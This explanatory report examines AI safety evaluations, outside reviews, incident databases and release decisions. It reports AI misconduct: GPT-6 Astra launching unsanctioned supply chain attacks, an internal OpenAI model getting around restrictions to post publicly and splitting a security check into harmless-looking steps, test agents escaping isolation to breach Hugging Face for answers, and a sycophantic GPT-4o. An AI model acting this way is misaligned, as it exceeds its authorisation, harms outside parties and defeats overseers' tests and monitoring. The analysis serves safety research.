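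OpenAI's jailbreak test combined 60 forbidden questions with about 20 ways of disguising each one, and its main metric covered only the most harmful tenth of the results. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of the failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that errors by their own grader caused most of this gap.

In one prompt, a landlord wanted to keep out families, old people and people with disabilities without saying so. Sonnet 4 refused, and the grader passed it. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria such as credit history and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone, and the grader wrongly failed it. The grader tended to make mistakes when a model redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing it. These mistakes affected every model but were more common for the Claude models. OpenAI would have had less reason to notice this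 if it had graded only its own models.

Another OpenAI test measures whether a model keeps to its standing instructions when a user pushes against them. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both beat o3, which OpenAI had expected because its testers had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models. In one case, the standing instructions told the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described what sounded like a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model rightly dropped the poetry and gave direct medical advice, but the test counted this as a failure.

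Neither company presents its numbers as a ranking. All six models were already public, so the exchange came too late to inform their release. Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They see more promise in publishing test materials for anyone to use.

### GPT-6 Astra inside and outside OpenAI

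AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a simulated security exercise in which the model could attack software outside the permitted scope. In a supply chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other programs rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5.

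The percentages for Astra and Sol are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If those are the actual counts, an exact test comparing the two proportions gives a *p*-value of about 0.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Astra's true attack rate is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 43%. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but zero in 48 runs would also be compatible with a true rate of about 6%, which is what AISI measured for Sol.

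OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an analysis by the software security company Socket, gives the counts behind one of OpenAI's claims. The table lists these counts alongside AISI's result and the test that OpenAI built after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

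| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed supply chain attacks outside the permitted scope | AISI | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| Substantial attacks on a forbidden target near very hard problems | OpenAI | 55.4% of runs | 0% of runs |
| Serious flags in simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 73 in 54,218 tasks | 34 in 54,218 tasks |

The last row is consistent with AISI's result. OpenAI's staff mostly give the models ordinary coding work, and a model could behave better on that work but worse in a hacking exercise. The improvement was uneven even within the coding tasks. Socket notes that Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

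The first two rows are harder to reconcile, because both tests measure whether a model attacks something off limits during a cybersecurity task, yet they rank the two models in opposite orders. The measures differ in that AISI's counts completed attacks, so a more skilful model would score worse even if it tried no more often. But skill can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also reports that Astra had a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity overall.

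Unclear instructions probably contributed. After AISI rewrote them to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra completed attacks on simulated internet targets only occasionally. It also often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. An agent that suspects nobody has read its question shouldn't treat the reply as consent to an attack.

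OpenAI's training may also have worked better in the situations in its own test than in those in AISI's. The two organisations could check this by running each other's tests on the same version of Astra with the same safeguards. Until then, OpenAI's 0% is weak evidence about how Astra behaves in other hacking exercises.

None of this shows how often customers would see such attacks. AISI tested Astra without its cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block this behaviour. In describing its cyber tests, AISI explains that it can do this as a trusted partner to measure what a model is really capable of. OpenAI also monitors the released model for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools. However, AISI names Astra's possible awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results, and considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

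Tests of Astra's capabilities agree much better than tests of its restraint. OpenAI placed the model at its highest level of cyber capability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports an average success rate of 59% on the company's long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol. In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Astra solved it in every completed run and Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

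Agreement of this kind is easier to reach because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation, whereas a model that holds back may do so for many reasons. AISI's success is still qualified, because it had disabled the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, and no human defenders were watching. Outside testers also make mistakes. In this test, a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

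Their tests also become too easy for newer models. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Zero Energy can still distinguish Sol from the two Astra models, and the Astra models from each other by speed and cost, but its success rate can't show any further improvement.

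### Covert tests by the US government

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, reported on 18 November 2026 that in covert tests, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each supplied information that could help someone plan an attack.

The GAO tested the products as the public could use them, with their filters and account controls in place. That makes its result more relevant to actual users than a test of a model without these safeguards. But no developer's score is comparable, because the GAO didn't reveal which product gave which answers, and the developers' published scores mostly cover single replies or models without their safeguards.

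MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO agreed with several of Anthropic's criticisms of the tests: they captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and didn't support comparisons between the products. The tests can therefore refute a claim that a product never helps plan attacks, but they can't show how often it does.

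Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots gave any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The objection is serious because a failure matters much less if the user could have found the same material in a few minutes. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), the GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. The GAO therefore showed that the safeguards failed, but not how much harm the failures could do.

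The tests took place in spring, so the companies had newer models by the time the report came out. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses with GPT-6 Astra and reported that the new model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. The GAO didn't independently verify this. The replay also favours Astra, because the investigators had adapted their requests to the older model. A fair retest would let them start again and adapt their requests to Astra.

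### Reviewing the developer's argument

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, which let METR judge whether the public version left out anything important.

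Two later METR reviews of Claude Opus 4.6's risks reached different verdicts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agrees with Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage and finds the evidence generally clear, though further analysis would help in some places. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

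Despite this finding, the risk may still have been low, since a poorly supported claim can be true. But a company that bases a decision on such a claim doesn't know whether the decision was sound. The finding concerns a judgment that Anthropic had based mainly on qualitative impressions and a staff survey, so rerunning the capability tests would not have shown whether it was well founded.

A developer can revise a report while an outside reviewer is still assessing it. METR (2026) published one review of the sabotage report as it stood on 11 February and another of a version it received on 3 March, with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) also published original and updated versions of its May review, and committed to updating it again if Anthropic's final text changed in ways that affected its opinion. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic revised its argument,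 and get a better idea of how much the first draft needed correcting.

In these reviews, Anthropic made the case and METR looked for flaws in it. A reviewer in this position may overlook a danger that the developer never mentioned. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a more independent approach, which METR tried in a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might act against them. According to a summary by METR, it tested the companies' internal models, read the models' reasoning and examined unpublished evidence about how the companies control their agents.

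### Access, time and the right to publish

Testers with little access can study only what goes into a model and what comes out. In its exchange with OpenAI, Anthropic couldn't use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. It also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools didn't suit the interface o3-pro required.

Deeper access allows different kinds of test. OpenAI says it gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards against biological misuse, models without some of their guardrails, its internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections, which lets testers check whether a second filter would stop a request that gets past the first. With everything switched on, a strong first filter would hide a weak second one. Attackers have none of these advantages, so testers with this access find more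 flaws than an ordinary attacker would in the same time.

Time and money limit how many trials a tester can run, especially on agents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A tester would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs. At that price and speed, those runs would cost about $500,000 and take more than five years of running time, though a tester with enough computers could do many at once. A tester who saw no failures in 12 runs could rule out only failure rates above about 22% with 95% confidence.

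Outside testers face the same statistical problems as developers, usually with fewer trials. AISI has released a tool that makes better use of a fixed testing budget by continuing to test where results are uncertain and stopping where they are precise enough. AISI also reports that raising the cap on computing power changes how capable an agent appears, so a brief outside test with little computing power may make a dangerous model look safer than it is. Outsiders also need to read transcripts for cheating, as developers do, because AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

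Developers usually decide who examines them, so a developer could invite a reviewer whose methods suit its model, or invite no one. The blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report but had not used it. A paid auditor also has a reason to keep the developer as a customer, and an unpaid one may worry about losing access. The GAO avoided both pressures by testing public products without telling the companies, but it had to work without inside information.

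Publication rights affect how much weight a favourable report deserves. If an outside tester has a 70% chance of finding a serious flaw when there is one, and always publishes, a clean report is fairly good evidence that no such flaw exists. If the developer can and does block bad reports, every published report will be clean, and readers learn almost nothing from it. In METR's pilot study, the companies could approve which unpublished evidence appeared in the public report, but they had no editorial control. METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted. Without that statement, readers couldn't tell whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid a bad result.

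Outside findings can also become public after a model's release. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and AISI's findings on supply chain attacks came out on 28 September. OpenAI may have known of them earlier, but customers deciding whether to use the model in its first three weeks did not have them.

### Promises and legal duties

Most of the outside checks described here happened because a developer agreed to them. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could see failed versions and internal disagreements that never appear in a system card. Their independence will depend on who can dismiss them and whether they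 can publish without permission.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor of internal controls would mainly check procedures, and could approve a company that runs easy tests properly.

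The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but lets providers do this themselves. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, asks for independent outside evaluators as well. It makes exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe enough and for providers that searched for a qualified evaluator but found none.

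## What incidents reveal and how to compare them with test scores

Developers and outside testers can only test for failures that somebody has thought of. Other failures are discovered during use and recorded as incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits. When a model with good scores is involved in an incident, investigators can ask why the inference from score to safety failed. The tests may not have covered the behaviour, or may have covered it only under easier conditions, or the people who approved the release may have disregarded a warning. OpenAI has published enough about four of its own cases to trace where the inference failed.

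### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began withdrawing the update the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release. Offline tests measured personality, general usefulness, and skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked with the model. Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic.

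The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but mostly because of its tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the model, a decision it now calls wrong.

The safety tests covered users who wanted something harmful, but in this incident the users meant no harm and the problem was the model's sycophancy. The user trial couldn't make up for this, because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also just added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, so the trial partly measured what training had rewarded and was a poor independent check.

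It is harder to say how much weight the testers' unease deserved, because OpenAI doesn't say how often they feel uneasy about an update. Their doubts are a much stronger warning if they have them about one update in twenty than if they have them about most updates. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good.

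OpenAI also added a sycophancy test, on which lower scores are better. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its fast model scored 0.052, 64% lower than the latest GPT-4o's 0.145. In early trials on real traffic, OpenAI found that sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The close agreement suggests that the test measures something that happens in real use. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, and if the same kind of grader produced all these figures, they would all leave out any sycophancy that the grader misses.

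### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* (2025) reports that they allege ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods. According to Tech Policy Press, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts". PPC Land reports that the complaint contrasts a 100% success rate on single prompts with 73.5% in longer dialogues.

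OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives the model a self-harm score of 1.0. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 1.000 on the standard test and 0.735 on requests for self-harm instructions in a harder, multi-turn test. OpenAI built the harder test from cases that its models had handled badly, so the 26.5-point gap doesn't show how much of the drop came from longer conversations. To find out, a tester would have to make the same request after one message, after ten and after a hundred.

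OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. OpenAI also said that its filters had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated its severity too low.

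Longer conversations are riskier even if the safeguards never weaken, because every reply is another chance to fail. If each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. If the safeguards weakened during the conversation, that chance would be higher, but the score on single prompts would not change.

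The weakness was therefore in the test format, because a perfect score on single prompts couldn't support a claim about long conversations with someone in distress. The allegations in the complaint don't establish whether this weakness contributed to Adam Raine's death.

OpenAI knew of a related gap by May 2025, when it wrote in its account of the sycophancy failure that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process. GPT-5 came out in August without release tests for emotional reliance or for mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. OpenAI added both in October and ran them on the 15 August version of GPT-5's fast model. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), that version scores 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for mental health, while the version released on 3 October scores 0.976 and 0.926. OpenAI had built these tests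 around its existing models' failures, so they make the August version look worse than it was in ordinary use, but its mental health score would still have been useful to know before release.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports improvement on three measures. The table compares the estimated reductions in responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards or that clinicians considered undesirable.

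| Subject | Automated tests | Real traffic | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The automated tests show the largest improvement in two of the three subjects, and the clinicians saw the smallest in all three. The clinicians compared against GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5, which should have made the improvement look larger, because OpenAI says GPT-5 already handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o. The clinicians may have noticed faults that the automated graders missed. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which tends to make a real difference look smaller. In any case, a developer that relied on the automated tests alone would probably have been too optimistic.

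In October OpenAI also created a set of difficult long conversations, on which it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that such offline tests typically start from a very long conversation that already contains bad replies from older models. They show whether a new model recovers from those replies, but not whether it would give such replies itself. OpenAI therefore added the simulated users, which respond to the model as the conversation develops, before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says the change was also made because models had begun to saturate some of the earlier tests.

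Danger signs can also be spread over separate conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced short notes that carry safety-related facts from one conversation to a later one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, but because the rate can't exceed 100%, it was at most two thirds if the 50% is a relative increase, and at most half if it means percentage points. So more than a year after Adam Raine's death, the model had still been failing in at least a third of these deliberately difficult scenarios.

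### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Based on its existing tests, OpenAI had cleared the model for limited use by staff, under monitoring. During that use, the model did things those tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but instructions that came with the task called for posting them publicly. The model followed the task's instructions and got around the restrictions on its working environment to post the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one kept trying for an hour until it succeeded. In another case, it worked around a security check in several steps, each of which could look acceptable alone.

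The tests failed to predict this because they suited models that worked for shorter periods. A test that stopped after half an hour would have recorded the first case as a pass, and a grader that judged each action separately could have passed the second. The model's persistence also made it useful, so OpenAI couldn't simply train it away.

Unlike in the first two cases, the model in this case never reached the public as a product. The limited trial did much of what a release test should do, because monitoring exposed the problem while few people were using the model. But the trial still had effects outside it, because other people saw the public post and used its method in their own work before OpenAI took the post down.

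Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because OpenAI gives no counts and designed the safeguards with these same failures in mind.

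OpenAI also reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. On the day it published this, its investigators were connecting other OpenAI agents to a break-in at another company.

### A test that caused an incident

The break-in was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says it happened during cybersecurity tests that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards to find out what its models could do. Agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their test. Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR figures reported in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700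 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, a team saw agents communicating and accessing the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July, OpenAI treated a system failure as a security incident, repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The people leading that response did not know what the other team had seen in May. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection.

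The test encouraged the behaviour. It contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. Test designers could reduce this danger by removing impossible tasks or rewarding models for admitting that they are stuck.

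A reader would have learned nothing about the attack from the test scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they continued because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so it could have counted the cheating as success without the break-in affecting the score.

### What reaches an incident database

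Several public databases collect AI incidents, mainly from news reports and voluntary submissions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in one. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was responsible, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident.

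Losses at each stage compound. If each of the six filters lets through half the incidents that reach it, only 1 in 64 ends up in the database. The share also varies greatly with the type of harm. A sudden, dramatic injury to an articulate English speaker has a good chance of being recorded, but a flattering chatbot that leads a million people to make slightly worse decisions produces no single event to report.

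Records of harm to children have the same problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 child-related incidents from three public databases and warns that the databases probably undercount slow harms, such as emotional dependence. Journalists, litigants, regulators and platforms supplied all the accounts, so none came directly from a child. The study also assigns each incident one main cause, although several may have contributed.

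People often dispute what caused an incident. A transcript can prove what a chatbot wrote, but not what the user would have done without it. Companies also make mistakes about the causes of their own incidents, as Anthropic did when it first explained why its models had attacked real systems.

The number of incidents linked to a company is also an unreliable measure of how safe its products are. In a study of 1,901 incidents, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. But incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, according to the study. A company with more users will also have more incidents even if its products are equally safe.

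Openness can also make a company look worse. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, finds that its counts depend on who publishes, so developers with mature disclosure programmes are more visible. All four cases above come from OpenAI partly because OpenAI wrote about them, and a company that had similar failures but kept quiet would not appear here. The registry also gives each coordinated event one record, however many people it affected, so a count of records would treat an attack by 700 agents the same as a single agent's mistake.

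### From reports to a failure rate

Even complete records of harm would not give a failure rate without a count of total use, which the databases lack. If a developer supplies that count, the remaining unknown is the share of failures that anyone reports:

failure rate = reports / (conversations × share of failures reported).

Suppose a product has 50 million conversations, and a database contains five reports of a certain failure. If people report 1% of such failures, there were 500, or 1 in 100,000 conversations. If they report 0.1%, there were 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. These rates differ by a factor of ten, and nothing in the database shows which is right.

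Chance adds more uncertainty, but less than the unknown share of failures that get reported. With five reports, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 1.6 to 11.7, a factor of roughly two or three in either direction. Collecting more reports would narrow that interval but would not show how many failures go unreported.

If all five reports are genuine, at least 1 conversation in 10 million failed. The reports don't set a similar maximum. Even if there had been no reports, the rule of three would allow up to 3,000 failures, or about 1 in 17,000 conversations, if only 0.1% of failures were reported.

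Trends are just as hard to read. The table starts from the second version of the example.

| Case | Conversations | True failure rate | Share reported | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| Twice as much use | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| More press attention | 50 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 20 |
| Safer model and more press attention | 50 million | 1 in 20,000 | 0.4% | 10 |

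In the last row, the model has become twice as safe, but reports have doubled. A well-known lawsuit could easily cause such an increase by prompting people to report similar experiences.

Comparisons between products have the same weakness. Suppose one product has twice as many reported failures per conversation as another. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain such a difference. For an observed ratio *R*, the answer is

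*R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1)),

which is about 3.4 when *R* is 2. For example, the two products could be equally safe if teenagers were 3.4 times as common among the first one's users and 3.4 times as likely to be involved in a reported failure. That is quite possible if one product is a companion app and the other an office tool.

There is little good data on how the incident rate is changing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a July paper on insuring AI agents, combines several sources into an index of incidents and reports a decline in the ratio between that index and an index of use. This evidently means that incidents have become less common relative to use, since the paper argues that duplicate complaints would hide part of the decline. But it also suggests that underreporting is growing as AI becomes routine and individual failures attract less coverage, which could produce the same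 decline without any improvement in safety. The paper's other sources are also biased. Companies that invest more in detection find more misuse, and the number of lawsuits depends partly on the market for legal services.

Developers can use their own data to estimate, at least roughly, how many people face a risk, which no collection of news reports can do. For example, OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It warns that such estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

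A developer can also estimate the share of failures that people report. If graders examine a random sample of one million conversations and find 20 failures, the 50 million conversations in the example should contain about 1,000. Five public reports would then mean people report about 0.5% of failures. The estimate depends on the graders' accuracy. Developers should make a separate estimate for each type of harm, because people are more likely to report a death than a rude answer.

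### Duties to report

Some laws now require developers to report incidents they might prefer to keep private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable class, to report serious incidents. Under the third draft of the Act's Code of Practice (2025), companies that signed would also give the authorities a reconstruction of the events and a root-cause analysis, including the model outputs that contributed.

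Such reports could contain far more than public databases, which mostly hold brief descriptions suitable for sorting incidents into types. A regulator could learn which version of the model was involved, what the user had asked and which safeguard failed. It could then check whether any of the developer's tests had covered the situation.

The duty has limits, however. A developer can't report harm it hasn't detected, and OpenAI learned what its agents had done to Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced the attack. A duty that covers only serious incidents leaves out most near misses, such as the alarm on 27 June. The public may never see what a developer sends to the authorities. Without figures for total use, a regulator can't calculate an incident rate from the reports it receives.

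Aviation has had a confidential system for reporting near misses for decades. *Quantifying Automation Risk* points out that health care AI and content moderation have less standardised equivalents, and recommends working with the organisations that use AI systems to get private data on errors, including those caught in time. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. If staff record 100 blocked attempts to evade a restriction for every one that succeeds, they can see a worsening trend in the blocked attempts long before there are enough successful ones to show it.

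### Setting the two kinds of evidence side by side

Tests can be run before any harm occurs, and they allow a controlled comparison of two models on the same prompts. Incident counts don't allow this, because the model, its users and press attention all change at the same time. If reports of self-harm conversations fell after an update, the update might have worked, or the most vulnerable users might have moved to another product.

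Incidents show real consequences. A test can establish that a model gave a bad answer, but somebody still has to guess how much harm that answer would do. An incident can show that someone acted on a bad answer, that a filter failed at the same moment, or that staff ignored an alarm. Most safety tests don't include users, filters or staff. In the Hugging Face case, the decision to continue on 27 June mattered as much as the models' behaviour.

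Evidence from incidents comes late. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and OpenAI's new long-conversation tests followed in October. Incidents are also a poor guide to the worst dangers, such as a pandemic, because even one would be too many. Until one happened, the record would be empty whether the risk was negligible or not.

When incident reports and test scores seem to conflict, the details of the incidents are usually more useful than the numbers. A pass rate of 0.999 is consistent with five reports of harm, since a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 50,000 failures in 50 million conversations. The developer should first check whether the test contained anything like the reported conversations, because otherwise the score isn't evidence about that failure. If the test did contain similar prompts and the model passes them reliably, the cause may lie outside the model, perhaps in a filter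 or an old version still in service.

### How an incident becomes a test

A developer can start by replaying the exact incident, but it can't learn much from a single case. It first has to work out which conditions mattered, such as the length of the conversation, an impossible task or two conflicting instructions. It then writes new cases that share those conditions but differ in other ways, and checks that the old model fails a fair number of them. If the old model passes them all, the new cases have probably left out whatever caused the failure. The developer should hold out some of the new cases to test the fix.

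OpenAI followed part of this procedure with its long-running model. It says that improvement on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in use, but gives no figures.

Incident records can also expose gaps in existing tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* sorts failures into twelve types according to the part of the system involved. InjecAgent, a public test of agents' resistance to prompt injection, has 1,054 cases, but they cover only three of the twelve types. Adding another thousand similar cases would make the score more precise but leave the other nine types untested. The registry shows that failures of those nine types occur, though it can't show how common they are.

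Tests written after an incident work best for failures that have already occurred. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the forbidden target in the test OpenAI wrote after the Hugging Face break-in, but it did worse than its predecessor in a different exercise run by AISI. Earlier, the sycophancy test covered one way a model can please people too much, but the release tests left out emotional reliance for several more months.

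Tests based on reported incidents are biased toward the kinds of harm that get reported. If newspapers cover sudden tragedies and ignore gradual dependence, a developer that builds its tests from news reports will have many prompts about sudden tragedies and few about dependence. Its scores may then improve on the harms that were already the most visible. To find the others, the developer has to look at random samples of ordinary use, talk to people who work with vulnerable users, and write tests for harms that nobody has reported yet.

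## What a release decision needs besides a pass rate

A high score, a favourable outside review and no reported incidents do not by themselves show that a model is ready. Someone also has to explain why that evidence supports the conclusion, and writing out the argument shows how little of it the score provides.

### From 99% to "ready"

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 99% of the prompts in a test, and the developer concludes that it is ready for release. The conclusion needs at least five further premises:

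1. The test measures the harm that worries the developer.
2. The prompts represent real use, or are hard enough that the model will fail less often in use than in the test.
3. The model behaves in use as it did in the test.
4. The safeguards around the model stop enough of the remaining failures.
5. The risk left over is acceptable.

Experts can check the claim that the test measures the harm by reading a sample of answers, including some that the grader passed, and judging what a person could do with each. For dangerous knowledge, a trial in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others with only a search engine gives stronger evidence. The difference between the groups' results shows how much more the model helps than a search engine does. Such trials are slow, and the task has to be a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one.

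A random sample of traffic can show that the test prompts represent current use. Deliberately hard prompts support only an upper bound on the failure rate in use, and the developer has to take that bound from the confidence interval instead of the score. For example, GPT-5.4's perfect score on extremism didn't mean that it never failed in use. The bound also stops holding once attackers find a technique that is harder to resist than anything in the test.

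Replayed conversations and measurements from earlier launches can support the claim that a model will behave in deployment as it did in evaluations, though OpenAI's forecasts were wrong by a factor of 21 in one category. To test the safeguards, testers can switch the layers off one at a time and have skilled attackers try to defeat each one.

No test can show that the remaining risk is acceptable. People have to judge that by weighing the risk against what users gain, comparing it with the risk from the model already in service, and considering who would be harmed. Outsiders can check this judgement more easily if the developer sets its limit on acceptable risk before it sees the scores.

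Doubts about the premises add up quickly. A developer that is 90% sure of each one is only 59% sure of all five if they are independent (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how the premises are related. Raising the score from 99% to 99.9% doesn't support the first four premises, and it supports the fifth only if the others hold. A model can still be safe when the argument for its safety is weak, but the developer then lacks good grounds for believing that it is.

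### Severity, likelihood and the risks nobody tested

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 public safety benchmarks and compared current practice with safety engineering, where risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its severity. They found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail. They object to calling that share a "probability" of unsafe behaviour, because it usually comes without a confidence interval and describes only the prompts tested. "Observed frequency" would be a more accurate term.

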